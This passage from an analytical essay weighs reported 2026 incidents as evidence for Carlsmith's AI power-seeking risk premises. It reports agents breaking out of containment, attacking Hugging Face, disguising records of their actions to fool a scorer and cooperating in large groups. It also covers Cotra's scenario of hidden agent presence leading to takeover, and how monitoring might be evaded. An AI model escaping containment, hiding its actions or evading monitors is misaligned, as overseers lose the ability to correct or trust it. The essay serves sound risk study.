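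| Agents enter OpenAI's research cluster, July 19 | Yes | No sign of it | No | Same day |
| Model reaches the internet during training, September | Yes | No sign of it | No | 18 minutes to human review |

The last four incidents all pass the low bar and fall short of the middle and high bars, even though 700 agents attacked another company in one of them and a single model briefly reached the internet in another. A score for how many safeguards failed, like the one nuclear regulators use, would separate these incidents much better.

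The states' no-harm category might also separate them. Agents in the July incident extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised, always on a small scale. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer probably wouldn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking.

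But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer for a developer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, and that small experiments don't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A regulator could answer that human investigators rely on the same records. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because a technique that hides an agent's actions from the scorer can hide them from people too.

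### What the incidents add to the estimate

With the low bar, the July incident would make the high-impact premise true if the agents count as APS systems. That alone shouldn't raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of disempowerment, since she should have expected some incident to pass such a low bar eventually.

With the trillion-dollar bar, the premise is still open, and the incident is evidence about it. Suppose a forecaster starts at Carlsmith's 65% and thinks an incident like this is 1.5 times as likely in worlds where the damage eventually passes $1 trillion as in worlds where it doesn't. She should raise her estimate to about 74%. If she thinks the incident is equally likely either way, she should stay at 65%. If she thinks low-damage early failures are more common in worlds where people learn in time, making the ratio 0.8, she should lower her estimate to about 60%.

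A likelihood ratio far from one would be hard to justify from the damage alone, because small failures are likely whether or not large ones follow. The details of the agents' behavior are more informative. Cotra's personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, often under pressure from other agents. She had expected a few separate escapes but found large teams working on projects that outlasted any single agent.

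This cooperation also bears on the disempowerment premise. Aschenbrenner gave that premise a probability of only 20%, partly because he expects misaligned systems to compete and restrain each other. The July agents cooperated despite having separate tasks and no instructions to work together, though some interfered with each other. Agents running on a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined in. But all of the agents came from one developer and had much the same goal. Aschenbrenner was thinking of systems with opposed owners, such as the American and Chinese militaries, and the incident is much weaker evidence about those.

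Much of the evidence concerns premise three, how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. If the incident raised a forecaster's estimate for that premise from Carlsmith's 40% to 50%, the overall risk would rise from 5.1% to 6.4% with premises four and five unchanged. A forecaster who adjusts only the high-impact premise could easily miss this. Anyone adjusting both should check that they aren't counting the same fact twice, because the 65% for the high-impact premise already assumes that alignment is hard.

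Another reason, this one to adjust less, is that OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products, to see what the models could do. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the setup and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100. A hundredth of the 700 attackers would be seven agents. This calculation is crude, since many agents joined only because others were already there. It could be too high, because there might have been no attack without a crowd, or too low, because a single agent was enough to start the message board that drew the crowd.

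Some agents also refused to take part. OpenAI quotes several that recognized the attack as unethical and left, and says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. So training had given at least some agents limits that they kept to under pressure. Others had doubts but went ahead when another agent told them to, which suggests that the limits weren't very reliable.

### Was it a warning shot?

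OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The incident mostly fits Carlsmith's narrower use of the phrase, which covers weak systems that people catch and correct. But OpenAI noticed it late, and the systems were among OpenAI's most capable, weak only in comparison with the ones Carlsmith worries about.

Cotra goes further, calling it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get." Compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within six more months. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. If governments and militaries came to depend on the same systems,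 the agents might eventually be able to seize power by force.

Her "more than halfway" measures how much worse the agents' behavior has become in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and isn't a probability. The second half could be much harder than the first, because the agents would have to stay hidden from people who were now looking for them. But her claim about the next six months is fairly specific, which makes it more useful than most statements about takeover. If agents still clearly can't maintain a hidden presence by the spring of 2027, she will have been too pessimistic about how fast they are improving.

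Cotra also explains why the next warning might be less clear. The July agents made little effort to hide from humans because they were focused on the scorer, which may partly explain why the incident was easy to reconstruct. She thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. This supports Carlsmith's worry that visible failures become rarer as systems become more strategic.

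Others describe the same events in less alarming terms. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. A reader who commented on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, suggesting that the system may just have been trying very hard to finish its task and hiding information because that helped. Another commenter asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on a machine with no internet connection.

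Neither Carreira nor these readers denied that the incident was a warning. The first reader's point does little to weaken the case for the risk, because Carlsmith's argument does not require malice. The question about the internet connection is a better objection. If ordinary security would have prevented the attack, the incident shows that one company was careless, but it is weaker evidence about whether humans can contain such systems when they try.

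OpenAI made some effort to contain the agents. It had tested the isolated environments and switched off internet access for the task, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. But it had left a route that a stricter design would have closed, and its monitoring of agents' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The incident is fairly strong evidence that developers will sometimes leave gaps that their models can find. This supports the high-impact premise, because Carlsmith's argument for it depends on some people deploying risky systems without enough care. It is weaker evidence for the disempowerment premise, which applies only after far more damage, when people would presumably be more careful.

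### Whether the response counts as correction

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the runs and isolated the main model. In Carlsmith's terms, this corrected the incident. He also hoped that failures would change how companies build later systems, and OpenAI has made costly changes. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models it meant to release. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests, which according to Constantin adds about 20% to computing costs. Staff are supposed to pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

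More changes followed in the autumn. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now thinks its most advanced models should have no live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment. It also revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, but according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admits that current models don't yet fully follow it.

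OpenAI has some evidence that the new monitoring works. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity with its current safeguards, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But replaying a known incident is an easy test, and OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. The September incident is better evidence because nobody knew it was coming. It was also a second escape, two months after the first, so OpenAI had improved its detection more than its containment.

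The most serious doubt about these measures is whether they will work on systems that are better at avoiding them. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. If this works, it removes a cause of the July incident, but the models may instead learn to avoid only the violations that monitors catch. Carlsmith fears that a fix could hide a fault in this way. The monitors also depend heavily on models stating their intentions in their written reasoning. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

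Outsiders can't yet settle this. OpenAI set the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's planned fixes. The investigators praised OpenAI's openness, but they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehavior to its causes in training and assess whether a developer's fixes address them. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Who does this work inside OpenAI is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies.

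Correction at one company also leaves the others free to continue. InfoCom reports that OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its most capable models, without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said this had nothing to do with any safety incident, so a forecaster who counts both delays as responses to warning shots would be overcounting. California and New York had passed their reporting rules before the July incident, so those weren't responses to it either.

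OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from its model of an AI race, in which alarm has little effect until someone changes the payoffs. OpenAI's pause shows that alarm can have more effect than the model predicts, at least for one company and for a limited time.

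The proposal leaves the hardest questions open, including who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture some important improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

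An optimist can point out that 18 minutes is a great improvement on eight days, and that a company racing its rivals gave up time and a product launch after an incident with no reported deaths and no published damage figure. A pessimist can answer that the company ignored signs for weeks, that a model escaped again in September, and that the best evidence for the fixes comes from the company that made them. Both are describing events well below Carlsmith's bar of a trillion dollars of damage. Under that bar, their evidence should change estimates of the high-impact premise, but it should change estimates of the disempowerment premise only to the extent that it shows how people would behave after a far larger disaster.
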